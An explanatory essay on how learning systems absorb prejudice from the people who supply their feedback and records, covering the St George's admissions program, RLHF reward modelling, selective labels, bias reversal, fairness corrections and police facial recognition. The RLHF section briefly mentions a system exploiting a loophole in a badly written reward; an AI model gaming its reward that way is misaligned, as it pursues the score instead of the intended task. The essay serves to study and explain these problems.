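# How Learning Systems Copy the Prejudices of the People Who Give Them Feedback

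## Reward, feedback and the people who supply them

Many computer systems learn from people. Some copy people's past decisions, some predict outcomes that people recorded, and some adjust their behaviour until human judges approve of it. If the people who supply these decisions, records or judgements treat one race or sex worse than another, the system may learn to do the same. Whether it does depends largely on who those people are and on what the system's designers count as success.

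*A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, describes an early case at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. The school wanted to save labour in the first sorting of applicants and to remove inconsistencies between selectors. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, studied how his colleagues chose candidates for interview and wrote a program to match. He kept modifying it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record.

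Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across the program by chance in November 1986. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the administrator at the keyboard, William Evans, to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian. The score was 19, low enough for an interview. Evans then entered the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37, which meant a rejection. Evans added that race affected the score much more than sex did. People at the school already knew about this. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and had seen nothing wrong, and when Evans raised concerns in 1984, a manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

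Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which had powers under Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), from the official record of Parliament, dates the Commission's report to 25 February 1988 and includes a minister's statement that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures.

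The program was doing what its author had built it to do. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that it was "merely reflecting that already in the system". Franglen judged the program by its agreement with the panel. A version that ignored race and sex would have agreed less with a prejudiced panel, so it would have scored worse on that test. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), a set of lecture slides, makes the same point about trained models in general, which look accurate under standard evaluation because the evaluation treats the tainted decisions as the right answers.

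Sources differ on whether this was machine learning. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes the old admission files as the program's training data. According to the editorial, a person fitted the program by hand. This made little difference to the applicants, since the target was the panel's grading either way. St George's was not an unusually bad school. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. In Collier's view, St George's stood out because its prejudice had been turned into a number that somebody could read off a screen.

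### Prejudice, error and disagreement

Feedback is any human signal that a system learns from, such as a decision, rating, comparison, click, correction or comment. A label is the recorded answer that a system learns to predict for each case, such as "interview" or "reject". Reward is the number that training makes as large as possible. Engineers often define the reward themselves, for example by giving a game-playing program a point for each win, but they can also derive it from feedback.

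Prejudice means treating people worse because of their group when nothing about the task justifies it. Lowry and Macpherson grant that a doctor needs good English and that some doctors from overseas lack it. A language test would address that better than a penalty on foreign surnames. At St George's, the need for good English could not justify the penalty at all, because everyone who applied through the national form would already have had a good command of the language.

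Random error affects a learning system differently from prejudice. Suppose a selector's score for an applicant is the applicant's merit, plus an error that is as likely to help as to hurt, minus a fixed penalty *b* if the applicant belongs to a certain group. Across thousands of applicants the errors largely cancel, but the penalty remains because it always lowers the score. The average gap in scores between equally good applicants inside and outside the group settles at *b*, and more data of the same kind gives a more exact estimate of the prejudice. A program trained on these scores can therefore remove the selectors' inconsistencies, as the school hoped, while still reproducing their prejudice.

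Honest disagreement about values is as systematic as prejudice, so it does not average out either, and it would remain even if everyone giving feedback were fair. One selector may value exam results, while another values experience of caring for the sick. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), prepared for the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, points out that reasonable people will disagree about what makes a "good" employee, and that some definitions can disadvantage protected groups more than others. This can happen even when nobody involved bears those groups any ill will. It may be hard to tell from the scores alone whether they reflect prejudice or an honest difference in values.

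### Three routes from human judgement into a system

A learning system copies prejudice most directly by imitating past decisions. The designer collects the decisions, treats each as the correct answer for its case, and fits a rule that reproduces them. St George's did this, and so would an employer who trained a hiring model on its own past choices. Barocas and Selbst explain that if the employer had consistently turned away graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, the model could learn to reject them too. Nothing in the records distinguishes the prejudiced decisions from the sound ones, so the rule is fitted to both alike.

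A designer can instead train the system to predict something that happened after the decision, such as whether an employee stayed, sold a lot or received good appraisals. This is sometimes more objective, but people still decide which outcome to record, and often they also produce the record. An appraisal, for example, is a manager's opinion. If managers rated disabled workers lower for equal work, a model that predicts appraisals perfectly will predict lower ones for disabled workers. Even an outcome that doesn't depend on a manager's opinion can be a poor measure of merit. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a firm that defines good employees as those who are rarely late. Poorer employees who live further from work are late more often because of traffic and train delays. If immigrants are poorer on average, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they outperform their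 colleagues in everything else.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the newest of the three routes, and chatbot developers made it famous. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the appeal of human feedback to the difficulty of writing a reward by hand. Success is hard to define for a household robot, let alone for a helpful conversation, and a badly written reward can lead the system to exploit a loophole. RLHF instead bases the reward on people's reactions to what the system does.

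Learning from feedback also has an advantage over imitation. A system that copies demonstrations struggles to do better than the demonstrators, and people often do not behave as they would want a machine to behave. Judging is easier than doing, so raters can recognise better answers than they could write. Raters may hold the machine to a higher standard than they meet themselves, but they still pass on any prejudice they apply when judging.

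### How comparisons become a reward

The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its outputs and use those preferences to train a reward model. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that get high scores from the reward model.

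A rater usually sees two answers to the same prompt and indicates which is better, perhaps on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that early projects reduced even an eight-point scale to a choice between the two answers before training. The preferred answer only has to seem better than the other one, so it may be poor or even incorrect, and the data doesn't include the rater's reasons for choosing it.

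The reward model turns these choices into scores. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that produces one number for each prompt and answer. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so, as Lambert observes, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the quantity to minimise is −log P(chosen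 preferred to rejected), which is large when the model scored the rejected answer higher and close to zero when it scored the chosen answer much higher.

In the last step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The raters no longer take part, so their judgement affects training only through the reward model, which is now scoring answers that no rater has seen.

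Suppose raters compare two answers to a request to recommend one of two job candidates with equally good records. Answer A recommends the candidate from the majority, and answer B recommends the one from a minority. Fair raters would split evenly, and the two answers would get equal scores. If these raters choose A 70% of the time, the formula fits their choices best when r_A − r_B = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model has then learned a penalty of 0.85 points for recommending the minority candidate. If that candidate were stronger, by enough that 70% of fair raters would choose B, the penalty would cancel the advantage and the two answers would get equal scores.

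Carelessness shrinks the measured differences between candidates but, unlike prejudice, doesn't favor one group. If fair raters answered a fifth of the comparisons by tossing a coin, the equally matched pair would still split evenly, so no penalty would appear. The stronger candidate's share would fall from 70% to 66%, and the gap in scores would shrink from 0.85 to about 0.66.

Optimisation can then make the prejudice worse than it was among the raters, who preferred the majority candidate in seven cases out of ten. A system that always gives the higher-scoring answer will recommend that candidate in all ten. This can happen without a field marked "race" if names, schools or places reveal a candidate's group, as surnames and birthplaces did at St George's.

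### Who gives feedback, and what earns the reward

The designers of any such system must therefore choose whose judgements it learns from and which outcome it earns reward for matching. At St George's, the judgements came from the existing selection panel, and the outcome was the panel's own grading. The school could instead have asked other people to grade the applications, or scored applicants on how students with similar records later did in their examinations. But it would have had examination results only for the students it admitted.

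Barocas and Selbst gave the problem its standard statement in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), an article on American employment discrimination law. Responding to advocates who expected data-driven methods to remove human bias from decisions, they argued that data are often flawed in ways that let algorithms "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers", usually without any programmer intending it, which makes the source hard to find and hard to explain to a court. They were pessimistic about repair because, when data come from past discrimination, there is frequently no obvious way to clean them, since nobody knows what a fair employer would have decided. Barocas and Selbst left room for exceptions, but the *Fairness in Machine Learning* slides state that mining prejudiced decisions *will* produce rules with the same prejudice. That claim is too strong, because biased data can produce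 an unbiased rule, or even one biased in the opposite direction.

A developer who commissions new comparisons for RLHF can choose who makes them, whereas an employer with twenty years of hiring records cannot change which managers made the decisions. In *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Liu (2023) argued that RLHF could reduce the effects of historical bias, unrepresentative samples and faulty measurement if developers balance the feedback across annotators of diverse backgrounds and expertise. Liu reported no experiment testing this, but cited preliminary results from other people's work. Liu also conceded that RLHF is itself open to bias, and warned that disagreement between annotators adds variance to the training data, which can cause confusion where the right answer is unclear.

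The invented example partly supports the proposal. If a quarter of the raters always reject the minority candidate and the rest split evenly, the majority candidate wins 62.5% of the comparisons and the penalty is about 0.51. Halving the share of prejudiced raters reduces the penalty to about 0.25. It reaches zero only when no such raters remain, or when others lean equally far the other way. The mix of raters therefore matters a good deal because of how they judge, and the diversity of their backgrounds is only an indirect guide to that.

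Lambert writes that professional workforces now generate the preference data for the most popular language models, but that no outsider knows how much of the feedback in the latest models comes from people and how much from other AI systems. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

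## When training on biased decisions copies the bias and when it reverses it

St George's had examination results only for the students it admitted. Outcomes like these, which can be observed only when somebody chooses to act, are called selective labels. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a police officer learns whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only by searching them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists cases from diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring, credit, financial auditing, wildlife conservation and social media moderation.

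Prejudice can distort these data even when every entry is accurate, because it affects who gets into the records. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that the same prejudiced officers can make a model harsher on a group or more lenient towards it, depending on what its designer trains it to predict. If the model becomes harsher as the officers become more prejudiced, it inherits their bias. Rambachan and Roth call the opposite case, in which more prejudice in the data makes the model more lenient, "bias reversal".

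### An officer with a lower bar for one group

In their model, a police officer decides whether to search a pedestrian. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, and every search costs *c*. The officer also gets an extra payoff, τ, from searching someone in the targeted group, which in the paper is African Americans. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, an idea that goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1950s. The extra payoff can represent dislike, a lower perceived cost or a mistaken belief, as long as the officer acts as if the payoff existed.

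Write R = 1 for a member of the targeted group and R = 0 for a white pedestrian, and let *p* be the chance that this person is carrying contraband. The expected payoff from a search is p + τR − c, so the officer searches whenever

p ≥ c − τR

With c = 0.4 and τ = 0.2, the officer searches a white pedestrian if the chance of contraband is at least 40%, and an African American pedestrian if it is at least 20%.

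The officer estimates *p* from information that goes into the record, such as age, sex, place, time and race, and from information that usually doesn't, such as how the person behaved. Rambachan and Roth assume at first that the officer combines all this information correctly, so τ is the only thing wrong with the decision. The model's designer has only the recorded information.

### Three things to predict

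The designer could train a model only on people whom police searched, to predict whether the search found contraband. Alternatively, the designer could train on everyone and predict the search decision, much as St George's fitted its program to the panel's gradings. A third option is to train on everyone but predict "searched and found", which counts a person as zero if police never searched them. Rambachan and Roth note that this last option is common in certain medical applications, where it amounts to treating an untested patient as healthy.

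Suppose some members of the targeted group have identical records. A third of them have a true risk of 0.1, a third 0.3 and a third 0.5, and the officer can tell them apart by cues that are not in the data. The search cost *c* is 0.4. The model must give them all the same prediction, and the accurate prediction would be their average risk, 0.30. The table shows what the model predicts instead.

| What the model predicts | τ = 0 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.3 |
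|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband found, among people searched | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The decision to search, among everyone | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Searched and found, with everyone else as zero | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

An unprejudiced officer searches only the people at 0.5, so half of the searches succeed. At τ = 0.2 the search threshold drops to 0.2 and the officer also searches the people at 0.3, which lowers the success rate to 0.40. At τ = 0.3 the officer searches everybody, so the success rate equals the true average.

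The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let μ be the average risk of people with a given record, and let *u* be the amount by which one person's risk differs from it. The officer searches when *u* is at least c − τR − μ, so the model trained on search results predicts

μ + the average of *u* among people with u ≥ c − τR − μ

Raising τ lowers the risk threshold for searching the targeted group. The people who newly meet it all have a lower risk than those who met the old one, so the average of *u* among the people searched falls, or stays the same if nobody lies between the two thresholds. The threshold for white pedestrians doesn't depend on τ, so their predictions don't change. If police then search everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed cut-off, they will search fewer African Americans, or the same number, when the data came from more prejudiced officers.

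The proof is shorter when the target is the search decision. Lowering the bar for a search adds people to the group searched and removes nobody, so the share searched, which is what the model predicts, can only go up. The proof is similar when the target is "searched and found". Each newly searched person used to count as zero and now counts as their actual chance of carrying contraband, which can't be less than zero, so the average can't fall.

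The results differ because prejudice enters the data at different points. In a model trained on the results of searches, prejudice changes who is in the sample, but every recorded outcome is still true. With the other two targets, everyone is in the sample, but prejudice changes the recorded answer. Barocas and Selbst's warning about inheriting the prejudices of earlier decision makers therefore holds for an employer who trains a model to copy past hiring decisions, but it doesn't necessarily hold for one who trains a model on how the people hired did in the job.

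### When prejudice produces less data

A prejudiced employer hires fewer people from the targeted group and so generates less data about them, unlike a prejudiced officer, who generates more by searching more of them. Rambachan and Roth show that the bias still reverses in hiring. If the three risks in the example are instead chances of doing a job well, and a manager hires anyone at 0.2 or above, the people hired average 0.40. If the manager demands 0.4 from Black applicants, those hired average 0.50. They were better than their CVs showed, and a model trained on their performance will predict the same ability for other Black applicants with the same CVs.

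The reversal also happens when decisions favor a group. A college that deliberately applies a lower bar to one group admits some of its members whose unrecorded qualities are weaker, and a model trained on the admitted students' grades will predict lower grades for the whole group. Rambachan and Roth point out that a model could therefore disadvantage the people affirmative action was meant to help.

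These results describe the best possible prediction from unlimited data. An employer who has hired five people from a group over twenty years has hardly any evidence about that group, however good those five were. Many fitting methods would pull the estimate for such a small group towards the estimate for everyone else, and the theorem does not cover this.

### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theorems with records of police stops under New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme. The data cover more than 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. For each search, they show whether police found contraband, the person's race, age, sex and build, and the time and place. They also include the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". Rambachan and Roth let their imaginary officers use this reason but withheld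 it from the final models, so it represented the cue missing from the data.

They kept only the searches of African Americans and non-Hispanic whites, and split them at random into two parts. On one part they fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, to predict contraband from everything including the stated reason. They used it to estimate the risk for each person in the other part, then "undid" every search in which that risk fell below a cut-off for the person's race, treating the person as if police had never searched them. A lower cut-off for African Americans simulated prejudiced officers, and τ was the difference between the two cut-offs. Half of the people always remained searched, but the African American share of those searches ranged from 80% to 95%.

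Finally, Rambachan and Roth trained a model on each of the three targets and measured the share of African Americans who landed in the top half of predicted risk. As τ rose, that share fell for the model trained on search results and rose for the models trained on the search decision and on "searched and found". All three shares therefore moved in the direction the theorems require, with real people's characteristics and limited data.

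The simulation kept the total number of searches fixed, so a lower cut-off for African Americans meant a higher one for whites. The white people who remained in the data were therefore riskier, which should have raised the predictions for whites. In the theorem, those predictions stay constant. Some of the measured reversal probably comes from this difference.

The simulation is also weak evidence about actual police. Its officers followed the search rule because Rambachan and Roth programmed them to, and it included only people whom real police had chosen to search. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) warn in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that stop records may themselves result from racial bias, and that ignoring this can lead researchers to drastically underestimate discrimination. They were replying to Gaebler and colleagues, who had argued that the concern may be misplaced.

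### Do officers and recruiters really see more than the data?

Reversal depends on several assumptions, and the easiest to test is that the decision maker has useful information that the model lacks. If an officer has no such information, people with the same record look alike to the officer. As long as the officer searched some of them, the search results would reflect the true average risk for that record, and prejudice would not affect the predictions of a model trained on those results. A model trained to copy the search decision would still inherit the prejudice.

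Evidence from Texas suggests that such information may be of little use. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, studied highway troopers who had stopped drivers for speeding. At a given place and time, which trooper makes a stop is close to random, so comparing troopers can show what happens when police search more. Troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often, and this held approximately within each racial group. If troopers could rank drivers by suspicion, those who searched more would have searched less suspicious drivers, and a smaller share of their searches would have succeeded. Given this pattern, a lower bar for searching one group would leave that group's success rate roughly unchanged, and there would be little reversal.

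At the same place and time, the troopers were about 160% more likely to search Black drivers than white drivers, and about 70% more likely to search Hispanic drivers. Yet searches of Black drivers were about 15% less likely to find anything than searches of white drivers, and searches of Hispanic drivers about 30% less likely. A model trained on the search results could rate Black and Hispanic drivers as lower risks than white drivers. This looks like bias reversal, but success rates were similar across troopers, so it is hard to attribute the pattern to a lower standard for searching Black and Hispanic drivers.

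Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, found something similar at a large American company recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company randomly assigned applications to screeners, some of whom granted interviews more readily than others. Applicants who got past a strict screener were no more likely to be hired than those who got past a lenient one. According to the theory, a higher bar selects people with better hidden qualities, but here it apparently did not. The screeners had largely the same CV information as the model and had not met the applicants.

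Li and colleagues also trained a model to predict which applicants the company would hire if it interviewed them. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people recruiters chose to interview, but only 4.2% of the people the model chose. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares a model trained on more prejudiced decisions with one trained on less prejudiced decisions, not with the humans it replaces. But an employer who switches from copying decisions to predicting outcomes can't count on interviewing more people from minorities. Hiring is also a decision by the company, so the outcome the model predicts may carry some prejudice.

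A third test comes from bail hearings in New York, where judges decide whom to release before trial. Only released defendants can miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained a model on released defendants, without race as an input, and applied it to 595,186 cases. They estimated how detained defendants would have behaved by using the near-random assignment of cases to 268 judges. The more defendants a judge releases, the closer that judge's records come to showing how all defendants would behave if released, so the researchers extended the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

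When the model was set to release 73% of defendants, the city's actual rate, it recommended release for Black defendants 7.9 percentage points less often than for white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. Measuring the gap on released defendants alone gave a figure 1.2 points lower, so selective labels hid a small part of the discrimination.

In a later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, the same economists asked whether repairing the selection would change the model itself (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024). The repair cut the average squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. Their appendix puts the gap in risk scores between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct at 0.025 before the repair and 0.027 after it, with a standard error of 0.009 on the second figure. If the judges held Black defendants to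 a stricter standard, bias reversal would have made the original model too lenient toward them, and the repair should have widened the gap. The estimate does rise, but by far less than the margin of error.

Most of the gap came from the model's inputs. Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and the model gave weight to such convictions. Past policing and prosecution could produce this difference, and a bail model would learn it even if the judges were fair. So bias reversal applies only to the prejudice of whoever selected the cases, and other prejudice can still enter through the recorded features.

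### The other assumptions

Rambachan and Roth also assume that the recorded outcomes are true. This assumption fails if officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore contraband carried by white pedestrians. Such false records can make the trained model copy the officers' bias instead of reversing it.

Rambachan and Roth also assume that prejudice takes the form of a lower bar. Officers might instead rely on stereotypes, or judge one group less accurately than another, and Rambachan and Roth accept that other models of discrimination may yield different conclusions. They do prove that the reversal still occurs when officers make random errors in judging risk, provided the errors are unrelated to the person's true risk and satisfy a condition on their distribution, which ordinary bell-shaped errors do. Allowing for such errors matters because even experienced judges predict reoffending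 badly.

The last assumption is that the model can use race. If the other features reveal race perfectly, the reversal remains even after race is removed. This contradicts the usual worry about proxies, that a model able to infer someone's race will discriminate against minorities.

If the other features reveal race imperfectly, the benefit can go to people who weren't the targets of the prejudice. Suppose the only recorded feature is neighbourhood, and almost all white people live in one and almost all Black people in the other. Prejudiced officers start searching low-risk Black pedestrians in the white neighbourhood. The success rate of searches there falls, so a model that isn't given race lowers its prediction for everyone in that neighbourhood, most of whom are white. If the extra searches had taken place in the Black neighbourhood, Black residents would have received most of the benefit.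 Rambachan and Roth conclude that letting a model use race can sometimes reduce discrimination.

### Lenient, accurate and fair

A more lenient prediction can be closer to the truth or further from it. In the policing example, where the true average is 0.30, prejudice lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.40, which makes the model both more lenient and more accurate. In the hiring example, prejudice raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.50, which makes the model more favourable to Black applicants but doubles its error. A model that inherits the prejudice can also become more accurate. The "searched and found" estimate is far too low when the officer is fair, at 0.17, and a prejudiced officer raises it to 0.27.

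The model can also treat equally risky people unfairly. Suppose some white pedestrians have the same records and true risks as the Black pedestrians in the example. The officer applies the ordinary bar of 0.4 to them, so the model trained on search results estimates their risk at 0.50. If the officer's τ was 0.2, the model estimates the Black pedestrians' risk at 0.40. A police force that searches everyone above 0.45 would search all of these white pedestrians and none of the Black pedestrians, although the two groups are equally risky and their average risk is below the cut-off. With data from an unprejudiced officer, the force would have searched both groups equally, but still wrongly.

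Rambachan and Roth argue only that if a model trained on prejudiced data is unfair to African Americans, a model trained on unprejudiced data would be even more unfair, since the second model is at least as harsh to African Americans and treats whites the same. They take no position on whether the first model is fair. Their conclusion follows from the theorem, but it is no reason to welcome prejudiced data. In the example, the extra accuracy comes from searching people whom a fair officer would have left alone.

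### When a correction for fairness is itself unfair

A common way to correct a model for prejudice is to aim for equal opportunity, a standard that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group. The designer achieves this by choosing a separate cut-off for each group. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) showed that the correction can fail when the designer checks it on selectively labelled data.

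Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, the applicants who would repay a loan have credit scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, in equal numbers. In the past, the bank lent to all of them in group A but only to those with scores of 0.7 or more in group B. A designer now uses the bank's records to set a cut-off for each group that accepts two-thirds of its good borrowers. For group A, the cut-off is 0.6. For group B, the records contain only scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so the cut-off is 0.8. The groups fare equally well in the records, but among all applicants, the bank accepts two-thirds of the good borrowers in group A and one-third of those in group B. A single cut-off of 0.6 would have accepted two-thirds in both groups, so the unfairness here comes entirely from the designer's attempt to equalize them.

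Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". The bank had taken chances on people in group A that it would not take on people in group B. They define a group's shift as the share of good borrowers accepted among all applicants minus the share accepted in the records, and prove that the gap remaining between the groups is the difference between their shifts. In the example, group A's shift is zero and group B's is minus one-third. Even if the bank was choosy with both groups, the correction will disadvantage the group with which the bank was choosier, as long as the difference holds over a wide enough range of cut-offs. In Kallus and Zhou's own simulated lending example, this was true of any correction that accepted between 58% and 95% of good borrowers in the training data.

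They too used New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict who was *not* carrying a weapon and corrected it so that it would wrongly target 11% of the innocent people of each race in the records. They then gave more weight to records from precincts and races that made up a larger share of the city's population than of the police stops. After this reweighting, the model still wrongly targeted 11% of innocent white people, but 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people. A stricter correction, which also equalised the share of weapon carriers the model missed, narrowed the differences. With it, the model wrongly targeted 15% of innocent white people and 22% of innocent white Hispanic people, and missed 22% of white carriers and 12% of white Hispanic carriers.

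This is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's result from records of the same programme, although the two seem to conflict. Both results begin with police who stop people from one group on weak suspicion, which adds many harmless-looking members of that group to the data. Rambachan and Roth ask how an uncorrected model's predictions change as prejudice grows, while Kallus and Zhou ask whether a corrected model treats two groups equally. If the innocent people from one group look unusually harmless in the records, the designer needs a stricter cut-off to reach the same 11%, and that cut-off catches too many innocent people from that group in the city as a whole. A well-meaning correction can therefore make the model too harsh on a group that an uncorrected model would have treated leniently.

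For their New York estimates, Kallus and Zhou assume that among people with the same recorded features, whether police stopped someone is unrelated to whether that person was armed. Rambachan and Roth reject this assumption, which fails if officers act on useful cues missing from the records. Kallus and Zhou also assume that within each race and precinct, the people police stopped and the people they didn't stop are similar on the remaining features. That seems unlikely, because those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion, and an average resident would probably give them fewer. The theorem about the remaining gap needs neither assumption, so it is more reliable than the percentages.

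Arnold and colleagues corrected their bail model in three different ways using only data on released defendants, as a designer unaware of the problem would. The racial gap in average risk scores fell from 0.025 to between 0.002 and 0.004, so little unfairness remained by that measure, though Kallus and Zhou measured error rates instead. One likely reason the corrections worked is that judges released 72% of these defendants, so the records covered most of the population, whereas police stop a much smaller and less representative share of a city's residents.

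### Finding the missing outcomes

Most remedies try to estimate the outcomes that nobody observed, since those cause the problem. Kallus and Zhou reweighted the records so that the rarer kinds of people in them count for more. Reweighting fails for any kind of person missing from the records. The bank in the example never lent to anyone in group B with a score below 0.7, so it has no such borrowers to reweight.

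*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced contraction, a method that uses differences in leniency between decision makers to compare a model with human judges, even when the judges have information that the model lacks. Arnold and colleagues also rely on these differences. Both approaches need cases to reach lenient and strict decision makers more or less at random, which courts and some employers arrange but many institutions do not. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) still describes selective labels as the core problem in evaluating such systems, because the data come from the decision process that the designers hope to improve.

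Other researchers predict the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that naive ways of handling missing labels do not guarantee fairness over time. It proposes combining the observed outcomes with a second model's predictions of the rest, taking into account the confidence of those predictions. In partly simulated environments, the method performed almost as well as a system given every true outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how much selectively labelled data can reveal about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

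The most direct remedy is to collect the missing outcomes. Li and colleagues built a second hiring model that scored applicants by an optimistic estimate of their chances, which favoured those whose chances were most uncertain. Interviewing these applicants supplied results that the company's old records lacked. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of the model's choices, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary model, although Li and colleagues had given it no diversity target. They estimate that the company would have hired 27% of the applicants this model selected, against 32% for the ordinary model and 10% for the human recruiters. In return for a slightly lower hiring rate than the ordinary model's, the company would gain information about people it had seldom interviewed. This kind of experiment is easier to justify with extra interviews than with extra police searches.

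## Choosing the outcome that counts as success

Collecting missing outcomes helps only if they are the outcomes that matter. Police files show whom officers arrested rather than who committed crimes, and a hospital that wants to know who is ill may find that its most complete records are its bills. An arrest or a bill is a proxy outcome, which is something measurable that stands in for the outcome that matters. A system can learn prejudice from proxies even if nobody has rated its outputs, because the prejudice affected how people made the records.

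### Recorded rates and true rates

Let *t* be the share of a group that commits an offence in a given year, and *q* the chance that police record an offender. The recorded rate is then

r = t × q

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and 100 people in each group offend. Police record 20% of the offenders in A and, because they watch B twice as closely, 40% of those in B. The files show 20 offenders in A and 40 in B, so a model trained on them estimates the risk at 2% for A and 4% for B, although the groups offend equally. If the police keep watching B twice as closely, next year's records will look the same, and a developer who checks the model against them will find it accurate.

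More data of this kind won't expose the error. Dividing one group's rate by the other's gives

r_B / r_A = (t_B / t_A) × (q_B / q_A)

Police files give only the recorded rate, which is the offending rate multiplied by the share of offenders police record. If one group's recorded rate is twice another's, its members could be offending twice as often under equal watching, or equally often under twice as much watching. Unequal watching can even reverse the order of the groups. If 12% of group A and 10% of group B offend, and police record a quarter of the offenders in A and half of those in B, the recorded rates are 3% for A and 5% for B.

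If police recorded 20% of offenders in both groups, the model would understate both risks fivefold but still compare the groups correctly. The comparison is wrong when police record a larger share of offenders in one group, which can happen even if no officer is prejudiced. Patrols may go to B's streets because more people there call for help, and the effect on the model is the same. This is the same kind of error as assuming that people whom police never searched were carrying nothing, and it can grow if the force uses arrests to decide where to patrol.

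Records can also include people who did nothing. If *f* is the chance that police record an innocent person, the formula becomes

r = t × q + (1 − t) × f

Suppose 10% of each group offends and police record 20% of the offenders in each, but *f*, the share of innocent people they record, is 1% in A and 3% in B. The recorded rates are then 2.9% in A and 4.7% in B, and more than half of the people on record in B are innocent.

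### The match threshold on the Police National Database

British police forces try to identify unknown suspects by comparing a facial image, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. Software from Cognitec scores each photograph's similarity to the image and returns those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold returns more people, including more incorrect matches.

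The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software for the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs balanced by sex and ethnicity. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer. In a further 3,914 it did not, so any match was false. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results with a threshold.

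| Threshold | Right person returned | False match, all volunteers | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At the 0.80 setting, searches for Black women were almost a hundred times as likely to produce a false match as searches for white women. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the margin of error on the white women's figure is as large as the figure itself, but chance could not plausibly explain the gap between white volunteers and the other volunteers. The false match rate for Black men was only 0.4%. The strictest setting removed the false matches, but it returned the right person for 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers. That difference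 would matter if police were trying to identify a missing person.

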